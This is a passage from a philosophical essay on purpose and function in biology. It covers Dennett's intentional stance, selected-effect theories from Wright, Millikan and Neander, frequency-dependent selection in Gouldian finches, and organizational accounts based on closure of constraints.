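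| | Step-by-step explanation | Explanation by a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate for having goals** | How a bacterium regulates its genes | A cheetah hunts in order to get food |
| **Not a candidate** | How a biochemical pathway works | A gene has the goal of making copies of itself |

Bourrat and Barron deny that a gene on its own is a candidate for goals, but they accept Richard Dawkins's practice of treating a gene as an agent trying to increase its number of copies, because it gives biologists a compact way to reason about selection. So describing something as having a goal can be useful even if it has none. A bacterium may have goals, but a biologist can explain how it regulates its genes without mentioning goals. Bourrat and Barron blame much of the confusion about purpose on people who switch between the four cases without noticing.

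Describing behaviour in terms of goals can also mislead. People once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which hid a more complicated situation in which the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s, V. C. Wynne-Edwards and others explained some animal behaviour as being for the good of the group or species. Critics replied that this ignored what happens to individuals. If some animals hold back from breeding so that the group won't run out of food, the others will leave more offspring, and the restraint will tend to disappear.

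Goal explanations are convenient because they leave out detail, and Bourrat and Barron trace such errors to that omission. They still value these explanations as a source of hypotheses, since supposing that a structure is an adaptation suggests what to test. In 2020, Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin accused biologists of an irrational fear of talking about goals. Bourrat and Barron partly agree, but think that ascribing goals to everything does at least as much harm as that fear.

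The two errors also seem to support Dennett against the view that goals are purely a matter of interpretation. Biologists found that the workers did not behave as servants of the queen would. If talk of goals were only a manner of speaking, it could not have been a mistake to describe the workers as her servants.

### Would a better-informed observer need goals?

An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to think of it as wanting the room to be warm, but someone who knows less about machines may find that helpful. If a system has a goal only when we need to mention goals to predict it, then the thermostat has a goal for the second person but not for the first. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* traces this objection to Dennett's own treatment of the lectern, which he excluded because we can predict it just as well without mentioning desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick took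 the objection further by imagining Martians so clever that they could predict human behaviour from physics alone. They would have no more need to think of us as having goals than the engineer has with the thermostat.

Dennett invited the objection in 1971 by saying that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. In 1981 he said he wanted to discourage that reading. He argued that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would work if we did is an objective fact.

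Dennett argues that Nozick's Martians would miss something real even if they predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he ordered 500 shares in General Motors by telephone. The market would have gone on in the same way if he had used different words or if another broker had made the call. To understand why, the Martians would have to see that these are all ways of ordering 500 shares.

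Dennett then sets up a contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear a woman's telephone call. The caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and the woman asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating details such as the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success with so little information would look like magic.

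This seems a good answer to the charge that the pattern depends on the observer, but it means that Dennett needs the pattern to be real and cannot rest his case on convenience. The Martians have no use for the pattern, so its usefulness varies with the observer's knowledge, even though its existence does not. Kant's imagined higher understanding plays much the same role as the Martians. Kant took the possibility of such an understanding to show that purpose might belong only to our way of thinking, whereas Dennett thinks that a mind which saw no purpose would have missed something.

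We can still ask why people notice these patterns and not others. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, suggests that when people learn about their surroundings, their brains extract real patterns from sensory data. If so, our nature would help explain which patterns we find, but we would not have invented them.

### Why does goal talk work?

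If we can repeatedly predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having goals, something about the system must explain our success. An opponent could say that having a goal consists in whatever explains that success, and that usefulness is only a sign of it. Dennett agrees that the success needs explaining and distinguishes two kinds of explanation. The easy kind is that a thermostat is predictable because somebody designed it well, and people are predictable because evolution has shaped them to believe and want roughly what they ought to. He considers this true but uninformative. The hard kind is an account of how the machinery produces the behaviour. An engineer can give one for a thermostat, but Dennett wrote in 1981 that "We just do not know" how the machinery in human beings produces theirs.

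Fodor's answer was that the brain contains something like a sentence for each belief. Dennett thought that some version of this would probably turn out to be right, because a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited variety of situations, and language is the only system we know of that could represent so much so compactly. But he denied that the success of the intentional stance proves it, and his dotted pictures illustrate why. He made one set by adding noise to clean stripes, and another by repeatedly sharpening the contrast of blurred clusters of dots. "Stripes" is a good short description of both, although only the first set began with clean stripes. Similarly, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without having them written down inside it.

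Dennett thinks that only some machinery would do. A simple thermostat's control unit could equally well regulate the water level in a tank, so little about it is specific to temperature. If we let it see people shivering, work out from the calendar that it is winter in Winnipeg, and shop around for fuel, it becomes very hard to think of another job the same unit could do. In his view, its inner states by then represent the room and its heating. He sees this as a matter of degree, with no point at which real representation suddenly begins.

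This is a persuasive answer to anyone who expects the same inner feature behind every successful use of goal talk. But it also suggests that the successes have quite different causes. We can predict lightning because of electric fields, a thermostat because of its designer, and the mouse because mice that avoided cats left more descendants. Dennett relied on this kind of evolutionary history in 1971, when he imagined visiting a distant planet full of unfamiliar creatures. He argued that if natural selection had been at work there, we could assume that the creatures' behaviour broadly suited their needs and predict it on that basis. Someone who thinks such a history gives the mouse its purposes can accept all of this and still regard successful prediction only as evidence of them.

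## The view that natural selection creates real purposes

Many philosophers think the mouse's evolutionary history gives its running from cats a purpose, whether or not anyone finds it helpful to describe the mouse as wanting to escape. On their view, a trait's purpose is whatever its earlier copies did that led natural selection to favour it, which they call its selected effect. García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject the selected-effect theory in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, but describe it as the most widely accepted of the theories that define a function by its causal history.

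### How an effect can explain its own cause

Biologists who say that zebras have stripes to deter biting flies are usually trying to explain why zebras have stripes. The philosopher Justin Garson points out that this is puzzling, because deterring flies is an effect of the stripes, and an effect comes too late to produce its own cause. The puzzle disappears if we distinguish a zebra's stripes from those of its ancestors. The ancestors' stripes deterred flies, so zebras with stripes left more foals, and the foals inherited the stripes. A living zebra therefore has stripes because its ancestors' stripes deterred flies before it was born.

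Even a small advantage can have a large effect. Suppose one in a hundred microbes in a population that reproduces by copying carries a variant that helps it digest the local sugar, and carriers leave 1.01 offspring for every one that the others leave. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 1% per generation. It has to grow 9,801-fold to reach 99 to 1, which takes about 920 generations (ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.01). An explanation of why nearly all the microbes then carry the variant has to mention that it helps them digest the sugar.

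This differs from sorting by survival, which by itself never increases the number of durable structures. In a microbe population that stays at 10,000, the number of carriers would rise from 100 to 9,900.

A useless trait can become common along with a useful one, as greyness did among the durable structures. If carriers of the sugar-digesting variant were also slightly yellow, yellowness would spread just as fast as the variant. But colourless carriers would have done equally well, so only digesting sugar is a selected effect.

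### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973 Larry Wright, who also proposed the plankton example, offered a formula for functions that did not mention natural selection. According to Wright, a thing X has the function Z if both of these clauses are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z happens as a result of X's presence.

A heart's pumping satisfies both clauses, but its thumping fails the first, since no heart is there because it thumps. Godfrey-Smith (1993) wrote in *Functions* that Wright's article had decisively changed the debate and that much of the work of the following twenty years had refined its idea.

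Wright meant the formula to apply widely, which exposed it to a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. He notices a leak in the hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. Releasing gas is a consequence of the leak, and the leak is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. Wright's formula therefore implies that releasing gas is the leak's function, although the leak is plainly just a fault.

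Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this result by requiring the right kind of history. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, says roughly that a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did something, and it exists because they did it. The leak is not a copy of anything. Neander defines function specifically for the traits of organisms, as whatever earlier instances of a trait did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and caused the genes behind the trait to be selected. A leak has no genes and leaves no offspring, so it has no function under her definition either.

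Godfrey-Smith noticed that several writers resisted being described as refining Wright's analysis. Millikan, for one, insisted that hers did not overlap with his at all. Wright had denied that "X is there because it does Z" is short for "X is there because things like X did Z in the past". Millikan complained that he never explained how a fact about what hearts do now could cause them to be there now. Boorse's example seems to support her, because the leak stays in place through what it does itself, without any earlier leaks.

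### Why a failing heart is still for pumping

Ancestral hearts made a thumping sound as they pumped blood, but the pumping kept their owners alive, and a silent heart would have worked as well. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart, while the sound is a side effect.

The theory also explains how a heart can malfunction. A heart too weak to move the blood still has the function of pumping, since it descends from hearts that spread because they pumped. Millikan thinks this is the main reason to define functions by history. If a function were only something a thing can do now, a heart that can't pump wouldn't be malfunctioning.

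Someone who bases purpose on present abilities might reply that the sick heart belongs with normal hearts, which can pump. Millikan asks what makes it belong. Similarity is not enough, because a piece of driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one. We also can't always go by what typical members of a kind achieve. Most mating displays may attract no mate, but their purpose is still to attract one.

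Another defence is that a function is what a thing would do under normal conditions. Millikan tests this on a mouse called Amos, who runs from cats but would not do so under water or without oxygen. If "normal" means average for mice, throwing all the other mice into outer space would change what is normal for Amos, and his main tendency under normal conditions would be to explode. If it means ideal for a mouse's survival, there would be no cats under normal conditions. Millikan concludes that we have to refer to the actual past conditions in which running away helped mice. This seems right, although it doesn't show how much of the past we need. She accepts that an exact double of a living person, assembled by chance a moment ago, would have no functions.

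Other philosophers doubt that the theory can explain malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Davies argued that if we group traits by function, a heart that cannot perform the function falls outside the group and so can't be a defective member of it. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replied by adding structure to the conditions for membership. Grouping traits by descent also seems to solve the problem, since a failing heart has the same ancestry as a healthy one. Davies and Arno Wouters also think that malfunction matters much less to biologists than to philosophers, but Sullivan-Bissett thinks that philosophers who want to explain thought and language in biological terms have good reason to need the concept.

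### What a part contributes

In 1975 Robert Cummins argued that biologists who describe a part's function are explaining how a larger system manages to do something, and not why the part is there, which he thought was the question that had wrongly dominated the debate. For example, the body can deliver oxygen to its tissues because the lungs take it in, the blood carries it and the heart moves the blood. We can then explain the heart's pumping by what its chambers and valves do. On his account, each part's function is its contribution to the capacity that we are explaining.

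This approach doesn't depend on history. We can work out what the pistons contribute to a car without knowing who built it or why. The approach also excludes the heart's thumping for a different reason, which is that thumping doesn't help deliver oxygen. But if we want to explain how a doctor can diagnose a patient by listening, thumping does contribute. So whether an effect is a function or a side effect depends on which capacity we choose to explain. The same method can describe how a part contributes to a disease.

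Millikan objects that clouds have a function on Cummins's account even though they have no purpose. Within the water cycle, clouds produce the rain that keeps the soil moist, so raining is their function in Cummins's sense. Cummins could agree that clouds have no purpose, because he deliberately left purpose out of his account. Millikan also finds his account illuminating about what a thing "functions as".

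Many philosophers accept both notions. Ron Amundson and George Lauder pointed out that palaeontologists usually cannot discover which selection pressures acted on an extinct animal and have to rely on Cummins's kind of analysis. A fossil jaw may clearly be strong enough to crush shells even if nobody can tell whether that is why it evolved. But the jaw's ability to crush shells is only evidence that it was really for crushing them.

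### Could Harvey have been talking about natural selection?

William Harvey knew the heart's function long before Darwin, and Wright, Boorse and Ernest Nagel all used this example to argue against defining functions by natural selection. They argued that if Harvey understood what a function was without having heard of natural selection, then natural selection cannot be part of what the word "function" means.

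Neander replied that a definition only has to capture the concept used by the relevant scientists, who are now evolutionary biologists. Millikan answered instead that her definition was meant to identify what functions are, not to describe what people have in mind when they talk about them. She compared it to the discovery that gold is the element with atomic number 79. People could recognise gold for thousands of years before they knew this, though they sometimes mistook other minerals for it. Similarly, the heart's close fit to its task was a sign that it had a purpose, but was not what having a purpose consists in.

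Millikan's answer seems better than Neander's, because it allows Harvey and a modern cardiologist to be talking about the same thing. But it depends on there being a single phenomenon behind the signs. Millikan accepts that there might not have been one, just as there is no single mineral behind the word "jade". She claims the evidence shows that there is one for functions, since organs, instincts, words and customs all have the kind of history she describes. The comparison with gold does not establish this by itself, because Harvey could have been detecting some other feature that hearts also have, such as their part in keeping the body alive.

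### Functions that change

Feathers may have spread first because they helped in courtship, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they were good for flying. If a trait's function is whatever first made it spread, a swallow's flight feathers would be for courtship rather than flight.

In the early 1990s, Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths independently proposed that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Flight feathers are for flying because birds with poor ones have recently left fewer descendants. This also explains how a trait can lose its function. The eyes of a blind cave fish descend from eyes that helped earlier fish to see, but they have lost that function because no fish in the population has benefited from seeing since it moved into the dark.

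Critics object that "recent" is vague, and that we often can't find out which selection took place when. The vagueness seems tolerable, since there is no reason to expect a function to disappear on a particular day. Traits that have not varied recently are a harder problem. If every bird in a species has equally good flight feathers, there are no differences for selection to act on. Defenders could reply that mutation keeps producing worse feathers and selection keeps removing them. But if mutation stopped for long enough, the theory would imply that the feathers had lost their function while they were still keeping the birds in the air.

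New traits raise the opposite problem. The first feather that kept an animal warm was useful but had no selected effect, because no earlier feather had done the same. Defenders can accept this and say that a useful effect becomes a function only after selection has acted on it.

This answer would be hard to accept for an antibody against a new virus, which also has no ancestors that bound to that virus. Millikan's definition therefore has a second clause, under which a thing can derive its function from whatever produced it. The immune system has the function of making molecules that bind to invaders, so an antibody it makes against this virus has the function of binding to the virus. Frédéric Bouchard and Garson have tried to cover such cases by letting a thing get its function from differences in what lasts within a lifetime, rather than from the usual differences in reproduction.

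### Flies or dark specks?

A frog will snap at a fly or at a lead pellet flicked past it, because its eyes respond to small, dark, moving things. Most such things were insects where its ancestors lived, so the frogs that snapped at specks were the same frogs that snapped at flies. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot make it the purpose of snapping to catch flies rather than specks, because both descriptions fit the history equally well.

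The choice determines what counts as a failure. When a frog swallows a pellet, its snapping has failed if it is for catching flies but succeeded if it is for catching specks. A theory that gave no basis for choosing would lose part of its advantage in explaining malfunction.

We can answer part of this objection by asking whether catching food or catching specks made the difference to survival, which is how we separated digesting sugar from looking yellow. Catching specks helped ancestral frogs survive because the specks were flies, which fed them. A frog surrounded by pellets would starve no matter how many it caught.

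The function of the frog's eye is harder to settle. Neander held that it is to detect small, dark, moving things, because the eye responds to them and that response helped ancestral frogs. Millikan looked at the parts that use the eye's signal. The tongue and stomach can do their jobs only if there is food, so she held that the signal is supposed to indicate food. Both accounts describe a real step in how ancestral frogs got fed.

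Neander's answer seems to give the better diagnosis of the individual frog. A vet who examined it after it swallowed the pellet would find nothing wrong with its eyes. We could say that the eyes worked but the frog as a whole failed to get a meal. This still leaves a problem for philosophers who want evolutionary history to determine exactly what the eye's signal means.

### Finches that fight and finches that don't

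Selection can maintain more than one variant in a population. Gouldian finches in northern Australia come in two main forms, with about one red-headed bird for every three black-headed ones. The red-headed birds have more testosterone and fight harder for nesting holes. The black-headed birds win fewer of these contests but put more effort into parenting and raise larger broods. Each form does better when it is rare, so neither eliminates the other.

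Biologists often illustrate this with the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a prize worth *V*. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves share it. Two Hawks fight, and the loser pays a cost *C*, so on average each gets (*V* − *C*)/2. If *p* is the proportion of Hawks, the average results are:

- Hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*
- Dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

These are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. Setting *V* at 1 and *C* at 4 puts the balance at the finches' ratio:

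| Proportion of Hawks | Average for a Hawk | Average for a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, argue that such cases undermine the main reason for accepting the selected-effect theory, which is its defenders' claim that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. The finches' extra testosterone is presumably for winning nesting holes. But to explain why a quarter of the birds have it, we also need to know that the advantage shrinks and then reverses as red-headed birds become more common.

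Christie and colleagues think the theory confuses the question of when the trait gave its owners an advantage over their rivals with the question of why it evolved. The two questions have the same answer if the conditions of selection stay the same, but those conditions often change.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, agrees that the function is only part of the explanation but points out that this is true even in simple cases. A full explanation of any trait must also mention its genetic basis and the alternatives available at the time. He imagines a population in which red-headed birds had driven out the black-headed ones. Extra testosterone would have had the same function there, despite the different history. Okasha sees no problem in this, because showing that functions are objective requires that we can work out the function from the complete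 history, not the reverse.

Christie and colleagues also imagine black-headed birds invading an entirely red-headed population. The proportion of red-headed birds only ever falls, so selection may seem never to have favoured their extra testosterone, which would then have no function. Okasha replies that selection can also give a trait a function by maintaining it. Once the two forms are in balance, red-headed birds would soon disappear if they stopped winning nesting holes.

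If a function is only one necessary part of the explanation, we need a reason to single it out, a point Dewey raises in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection*. Part of the answer may be that the other parts, such as the available alternatives, are not things that the trait does. But extra testosterone also causes costly fights, which help to explain why no more than a quarter of the birds have it, so we still need a reason to single out winning nesting holes. One reason is that winning nesting holes explains why there are any red-headed birds at all, which seems close to what people want to know when they ask what a trait is for.

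Garson defends a similar view on historical grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks Christie and colleagues have mistaken what functions are supposed to explain. People have debated final causes for two thousand years, and in that debate they often need to mention a trait's recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if the full explanation is more complicated.

Christie and colleagues also complain that the theory's defenders rarely specify how much selection is enough. A single new copy of a variant with a 1% advantage usually dies out by chance. By the standard approximation, it has about a 2% chance of taking over a large population. If it does take over, we could attribute this mostly to luck. But a variant with no advantage would have a 0.01% chance in a population of 10,000, so the advantage made success about 200 times more likely. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury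 thinks that any degree of selection is enough to give a trait a function. This rule is clear, but it means that a trait could owe its function to an effect that hardly influenced its spread.

Okasha thinks harder cases arise when a population never reaches a stable mix of types. For example, three types could behave like rock, paper and scissors, each beating one rival and losing to the other. Their proportions might then cycle indefinitely, and at any time some animals would belong to a type that was losing. He concludes that this kind of selection will not always produce functions. He also raises a problem for animals that fight on some occasions and give way on others. Natural selection can favour fighting a quarter of the time, but an animal wins a nesting hole through an individual fight, so it is unclear whether the function belongs to that fight or to the pattern of fighting a quarter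 of the time.

### From the functions of traits to the goals of animals

The purposes attributed to natural selection so far belong only to traits and behaviour, whereas a goal can belong to the whole animal. Evolutionary biologists often treat the function of a behaviour as if it were the animal's own goal. For example, they may say that female rats kill malformed offspring because the rats know these offspring will not survive and don't want to waste resources on them.

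Okasha argues that this goes beyond stating the function by assuming that the animal has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall end, its survival and reproduction. Similarly, we can make sense of a person who occasionally acts against their own aims, but if their aims and actions conflict too much, we can no longer tell what they are trying to do.

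An organism's traits sometimes serve conflicting purposes. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome that destroys all the sperm carrying a Y. An ordinary male with 100 offspring passes his X to about 50 of them. If a male with the destructive X has only 80 offspring because he has fewer sperm, he passes it to all 80, so the chromosome spreads even though he has fewer young. Most of his traits, such as his mating behaviour, help him to reproduce, but this one reduces the number of his offspring.

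Another case is an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. The fluke makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The rest of the time the ant forages much as other ants do, so it behaves as if it had two incompatible goals. Selection can explain both behaviors, but the climbing benefits the fluke.

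Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, and we could explain the killing by how it benefits the gene, but it would not make sense to say that the mouse was trying to leave more surviving young.

The destructive X chromosome also shows that the main versions of the selected-effect theory can conflict. On Millikan's definition, destroying sperm seems to be one of the chromosome's functions, since copies of it exist today because earlier copies destroyed sperm. Neander's definition seems to exclude this function, because it requires the effect to have helped the fly's ancestors pass on their genes, either directly or through relatives.

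Okasha thinks such breakdowns are fairly common but usually minor, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, for instance, its two copies of a gene normally have an equal chance of getting into each one, so a gene can usually spread only by helping the whole animal. Okasha concludes that describing animals as agents with goals captures a real pattern that a list of the functions of their separate traits would leave out.

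But Okasha doesn't conclude that the animals want anything. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say that they want the queen's offspring raised instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true, and that the bee is just responding to its hormones. The "goal" here is the evolutionary function of eating the eggs, not anything in the bee that causes it to eat them. Eating the eggs could have the same evolutionary function in an animal that understood whose eggs they were, so we can't tell from the function alone whether the bee has a goal of its own.

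## The view that self-maintenance creates real purposes

A bee has to keep eating and breathing or it will soon die and decay, whereas a stone lasts without doing anything. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists think this difference gives the bee purposes of its own. They hold that a system has purposes when its continued existence depends partly on its own activity. Natural selection may explain how such systems became so elaborate, but on this view their purposes depend on how they keep themselves going now.

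### From autopoiesis to closure of constraints

Kant noticed that a tree's leaves feed the branches that produced them. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system continually produces its own parts, as a cell does when it replaces its proteins. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, contrast this with a rock, whose pieces don't dissolve when it breaks, and a computer, whose components survive when someone takes it apart.

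They also think that the idea of autopoiesis is too vague, because many natural processes are cyclical. Water evaporates, falls as rain and runs back to the sea, and we need some reason to say that a cell makes itself and the water cycle doesn't. Montévil and Mossio look for the reason in what they call constraints. A constraint affects a process, but the process doesn't change the constraint's relevant features while it is happening. A ramp, for example, guides a ball that rolls down it and is the same afterwards. The ball doesn't build or repair the ramp. Mountains likewise affect where rain falls, but the rain doesn't build mountains.

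In a cell, the constraints help to produce one another. We can trace this from a single enzyme:

1. The enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction. The reaction uses up its starting materials but leaves the enzyme as it was, so the enzyme is a constraint on the reaction.
2. Enzymes eventually break down and the cell has to replace them. Structures called ribosomes build the replacements by following the sequence of a molecule of messenger RNA. This uses up neither the ribosomes nor the RNA, so both are constraints on the production of the enzyme, which depends on them.
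3. Ribosomes and messenger RNA break down too. The cell makes new ones from the instructions in its DNA, with the help of other enzymes.
4. These reactions need a membrane that keeps the cell's molecules concentrated enough. The membrane also needs renewing, and enzymes make the fatty molecules that renew it.

In a cell, each constraint, meaning a part that channels a process, depends on other constraints, and together they keep one another going. This organization is called closure of constraints. The cell itself remains open, because it constantly takes in food and gives off waste and heat.

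Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the time scale. An enzyme changes briefly while it is attached to another molecule, and over a longer period it falls apart. The reaction largely fixes the relevant scale, so theorists have little room to choose one that gives the answer they want. The test is whether the enzyme is the same at the end of the reaction as at the start.

### Why self-maintenance might amount to purpose

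Mossio and Bich (2017) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that living things determine themselves, in that their activity helps to produce the conditions they need to exist. They conclude that this circular dependence, called closure, gives teleology a basis in nature. For example, a cell contains a certain enzyme partly because of what the enzyme does, since its effects help to maintain the cell, which then makes more of the enzyme. This involves no backward causation, because existing enzymes contribute to the production of later ones.

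Self-maintenance may also provide a standard of success. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) argues that a self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, so the conditions of its existence are the norms for its activity. A thermostat has no such standard of its own, because its existence doesn't depend on whether it keeps the room warm.

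A sceptic could reply that "must" means very little here. A snowball must stay cold or it will melt, but nobody thinks a melting snowball has failed at anything. One difference is that a snowball does nothing to stay cold, whereas a cell's activity helps determine whether it continues to exist. That makes continued existence a less arbitrary end than the temperature at which we like our ice cream. But it doesn't quite show that continuing to exist is good for the cell, or that an animal's other ends matter only because they help it to survive. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) criticises the theory for concentrating on how purpose is physically possible while taking a narrow view of what explanations by purpose can contain.

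### Functions in a working body

Mossio and colleagues define a function by three conditions. A trait has a function if:

1. it contributes to maintaining the organization of a system;
2. that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait;
3. the system produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart's pumping meets all three conditions. It carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them, and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity stable. The body grows the heart and keeps it alive, partly with the blood that the heart pumps. The body also produces many other organs that do different jobs. The oxygen we breathe meets the first condition but not the second, because our bodies don't make it, so Mossio and colleagues say it is useful but has no function.

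They point out that their definition fits Wright's formula, on which a heart is there because it pumps. It also seems to answer Millikan's complaint that Wright never explained how a heart's present activity could cause it to be there, since a heart that stopped pumping yesterday would not be in working order today. The definition excludes Boorse's leaking hose because the leak doesn't help to maintain anything that produces leaks.

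This account avoids the selected-effect theory's difficulties with feathers. The first feather that kept an animal warm could have a function immediately, and flight feathers keep their function as long as they help birds stay alive, whether or not selection still acts on them. Mossio and colleagues object that, on the selected-effect theory, we learn nothing about what a trait contributes now from knowing its function.

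Mossio and colleagues' own account has trouble explaining failure. A heart that no longer moves the blood doesn't meet the first condition, so strictly it seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. They reply that we should judge a trait by the class of systems its owner belongs to, and that in human beings hearts maintain the body by pumping. This again raises Millikan's question of what makes the failing heart belong with other hearts. If the answer is its ancestry, the account depends partly on history, though not necessarily on a history of selection.

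These accounts also count more things as functions than most philosophers would like. An eye has a function although people can live without sight, because a sighted person's way of life depends on it. A heart's thumping could acquire a "secondary" function if doctors use it to keep the patient alive, and noses could have the secondary function of holding up glasses. The "primary" function is the one that belongs to the simplest organization capable of maintaining the trait. This distinguishes the heart's pumping from its thumping, but it contradicts the ordinary view that thumping isn't a function at all.

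### Candle flames and hurricanes

A candle flame also helps to sustain itself. It vaporizes wax, keeps the vapour hot enough to burn, and makes air rise, which draws in oxygen and carries away the waste gases. A hurricane draws in the moist air that feeds it. If self-maintenance is the source of purpose, the flame and the hurricane seem to have purposes too.

In 2009 Mossio and colleagues accepted much of this. They used "closure" more broadly, for any circular dependence between an overall pattern and the small-scale processes that produce it. They held that such closure is enough to ground ends and norms, and that flames and hurricanes have it. But they denied that the parts of a flame have functions, because a flame fails their third condition. Its many kinds of molecule all combine to produce a single pattern, which sustains the burning. A cell, by contrast, makes separate structures,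 such as a membrane and DNA, which help maintain it in different ways.

The third condition has a reasonable motive, since it makes little sense to ask what each part is for unless the parts do different things. But it may not exclude even the candle. Michael Faraday explained in his lectures on the candle that the rising air cools the outer edge of the wax, so the flame melts a hollow with a solid rim that holds the liquid fuel. The flame has therefore produced a separate structure that helps keep it burning, which appears to satisfy all three conditions. Hurricanes have separate structures too. Air rises through the wall of cloud around the eye within hours, but the wall can last for days and channels the air that follows.

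Defenders could answer that the flame didn't make its wick or its wax, and that one cup is very little organization. A cell makes nearly all the structures that channel its processes, and those structures depend on one another. The difference is large but seems to be one of degree, so it may show only that a flame has very little purpose. Mossio and Bich consider it highly unlikely that anything outside biology achieves closure of constraints, but they describe it as controversial whether systems like flames have some simpler form of self-determination.

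Another proposal is that a self-maintaining network of reactions is goal-directed only if it can survive disturbances. It appears in Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, an account of ORIGO, a 2020–2023 project at the Free University of Brussels (VUB) on how networks of reactions come to maintain themselves. This requirement excludes the columns of circulating liquid that form in a pan on a stove, because a slightly smaller temperature difference may destroy them. It may not exclude hurricanes, since Hurricane Katrina weakened as it crossed Florida in 2005 and grew stronger again over the Gulf of Mexico. The project's summary, Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, is more permissive and describes all self-maintaining networks as directed at their own maintenance from the moment they exist.

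### Could selection have produced the first goals?

The ORIGO researchers were mainly interested in what they saw as a gap in evolutionary theory. The theory explains how living things became better at surviving but, Center Leo Apostel argues, not how survival first became a goal. Selection needs things that last long enough to reproduce. If those things had to act to keep themselves going, and acting this way counts as having a goal, then the first goals came before selection.

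Sherman and Deacon (2007) make a similar argument in *Teleology for the Perplexed* and describe a simple system that could have come first. Suppose that molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The number of molecules doubles with each round, but the raw materials soon run out and the molecules drift apart.

Now suppose the reactions also produce molecules that stick together to form hollow shells, like the coats of viruses. Shells would tend to form near the reactions and trap some of A, B and C inside. The reactions would soon stop for lack of raw materials, but the molecules would stay together. If something later broke the shell open near fresh materials, the reactions would restart and produce new shells, perhaps several. Sherman and Deacon call this hypothetical system an "autocell". It isn't alive, but it can repair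 and copy itself, so natural selection could begin to act on it. They think its shell already has a function, which is to protect the process that produces it.

The autocell doesn't fit the idea of self-maintenance perfectly, because its activity maintains it only in occasional bursts. While the shell is closed, nothing inside is reacting, and the autocell lasts in much the same way as a pebble.

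Someone who thinks that selection creates purposes can accept this whole account. Selection also needs energy and suitable chemistry, and that doesn't show that energy has goals. On this view, the first shell was useful but had no function, like the first warm feather. Later shells acquired a function when autocells with better shells left more descendants. This view is consistent, but it implies that two identical shells could protect their contents in the same way and only one would have the function of protecting them.

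Selection also does not seem to require self-maintenance. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA from a virus in a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copied it, then repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83% of its length, because shorter molecules took less time to copy. Selection had changed the RNA even though the RNA did not repair itself or make the enzyme.

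Sherman and Deacon object to such experiments as models of how life began. They compare researchers who start with parts from living things to a forgetful watchmaker who reassembles a watch he once took apart and concludes that watches might come together by accident. The comparison is fair to Spiegelman's experiment, since its enzyme came from infected bacteria. But the experiment still shows that selection can act on things that don't maintain themselves. The priority argument therefore seems to need a premise about what was available on the early Earth. Even with that premise, it would show that self-maintenance came first but leave open whether self-maintenance is enough for a goal.

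### Does reproduction bring history back in?

Pacific salmon swim upstream, breed and die. A female's eggs do nothing to keep her alive, so they fail the first condition for having a function. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function in relation to the individual. They suggest that these traits have a function in relation to a larger self-maintaining system with individuals as its parts, such as a succession of generations, but they admitted in 2009 that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno tried to provide one in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011) by treating parent and offspring as stages of one continuing organization.

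Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez objected in 2016 that this turns the organizational account into a historical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that closure has to extend across generations to cover what parents pass on to their young, and that it then has the same structure as Wright's formula. The yolk of a hen's egg, for example, feeds the chick but does nothing to maintain the hen that made it. Feeding the chick helps explain why yolk exists only because the chick may grow up and make yolk of her own. So to explain why a hen makes yolk, we have to mention the yolk that fed her before she hatched.

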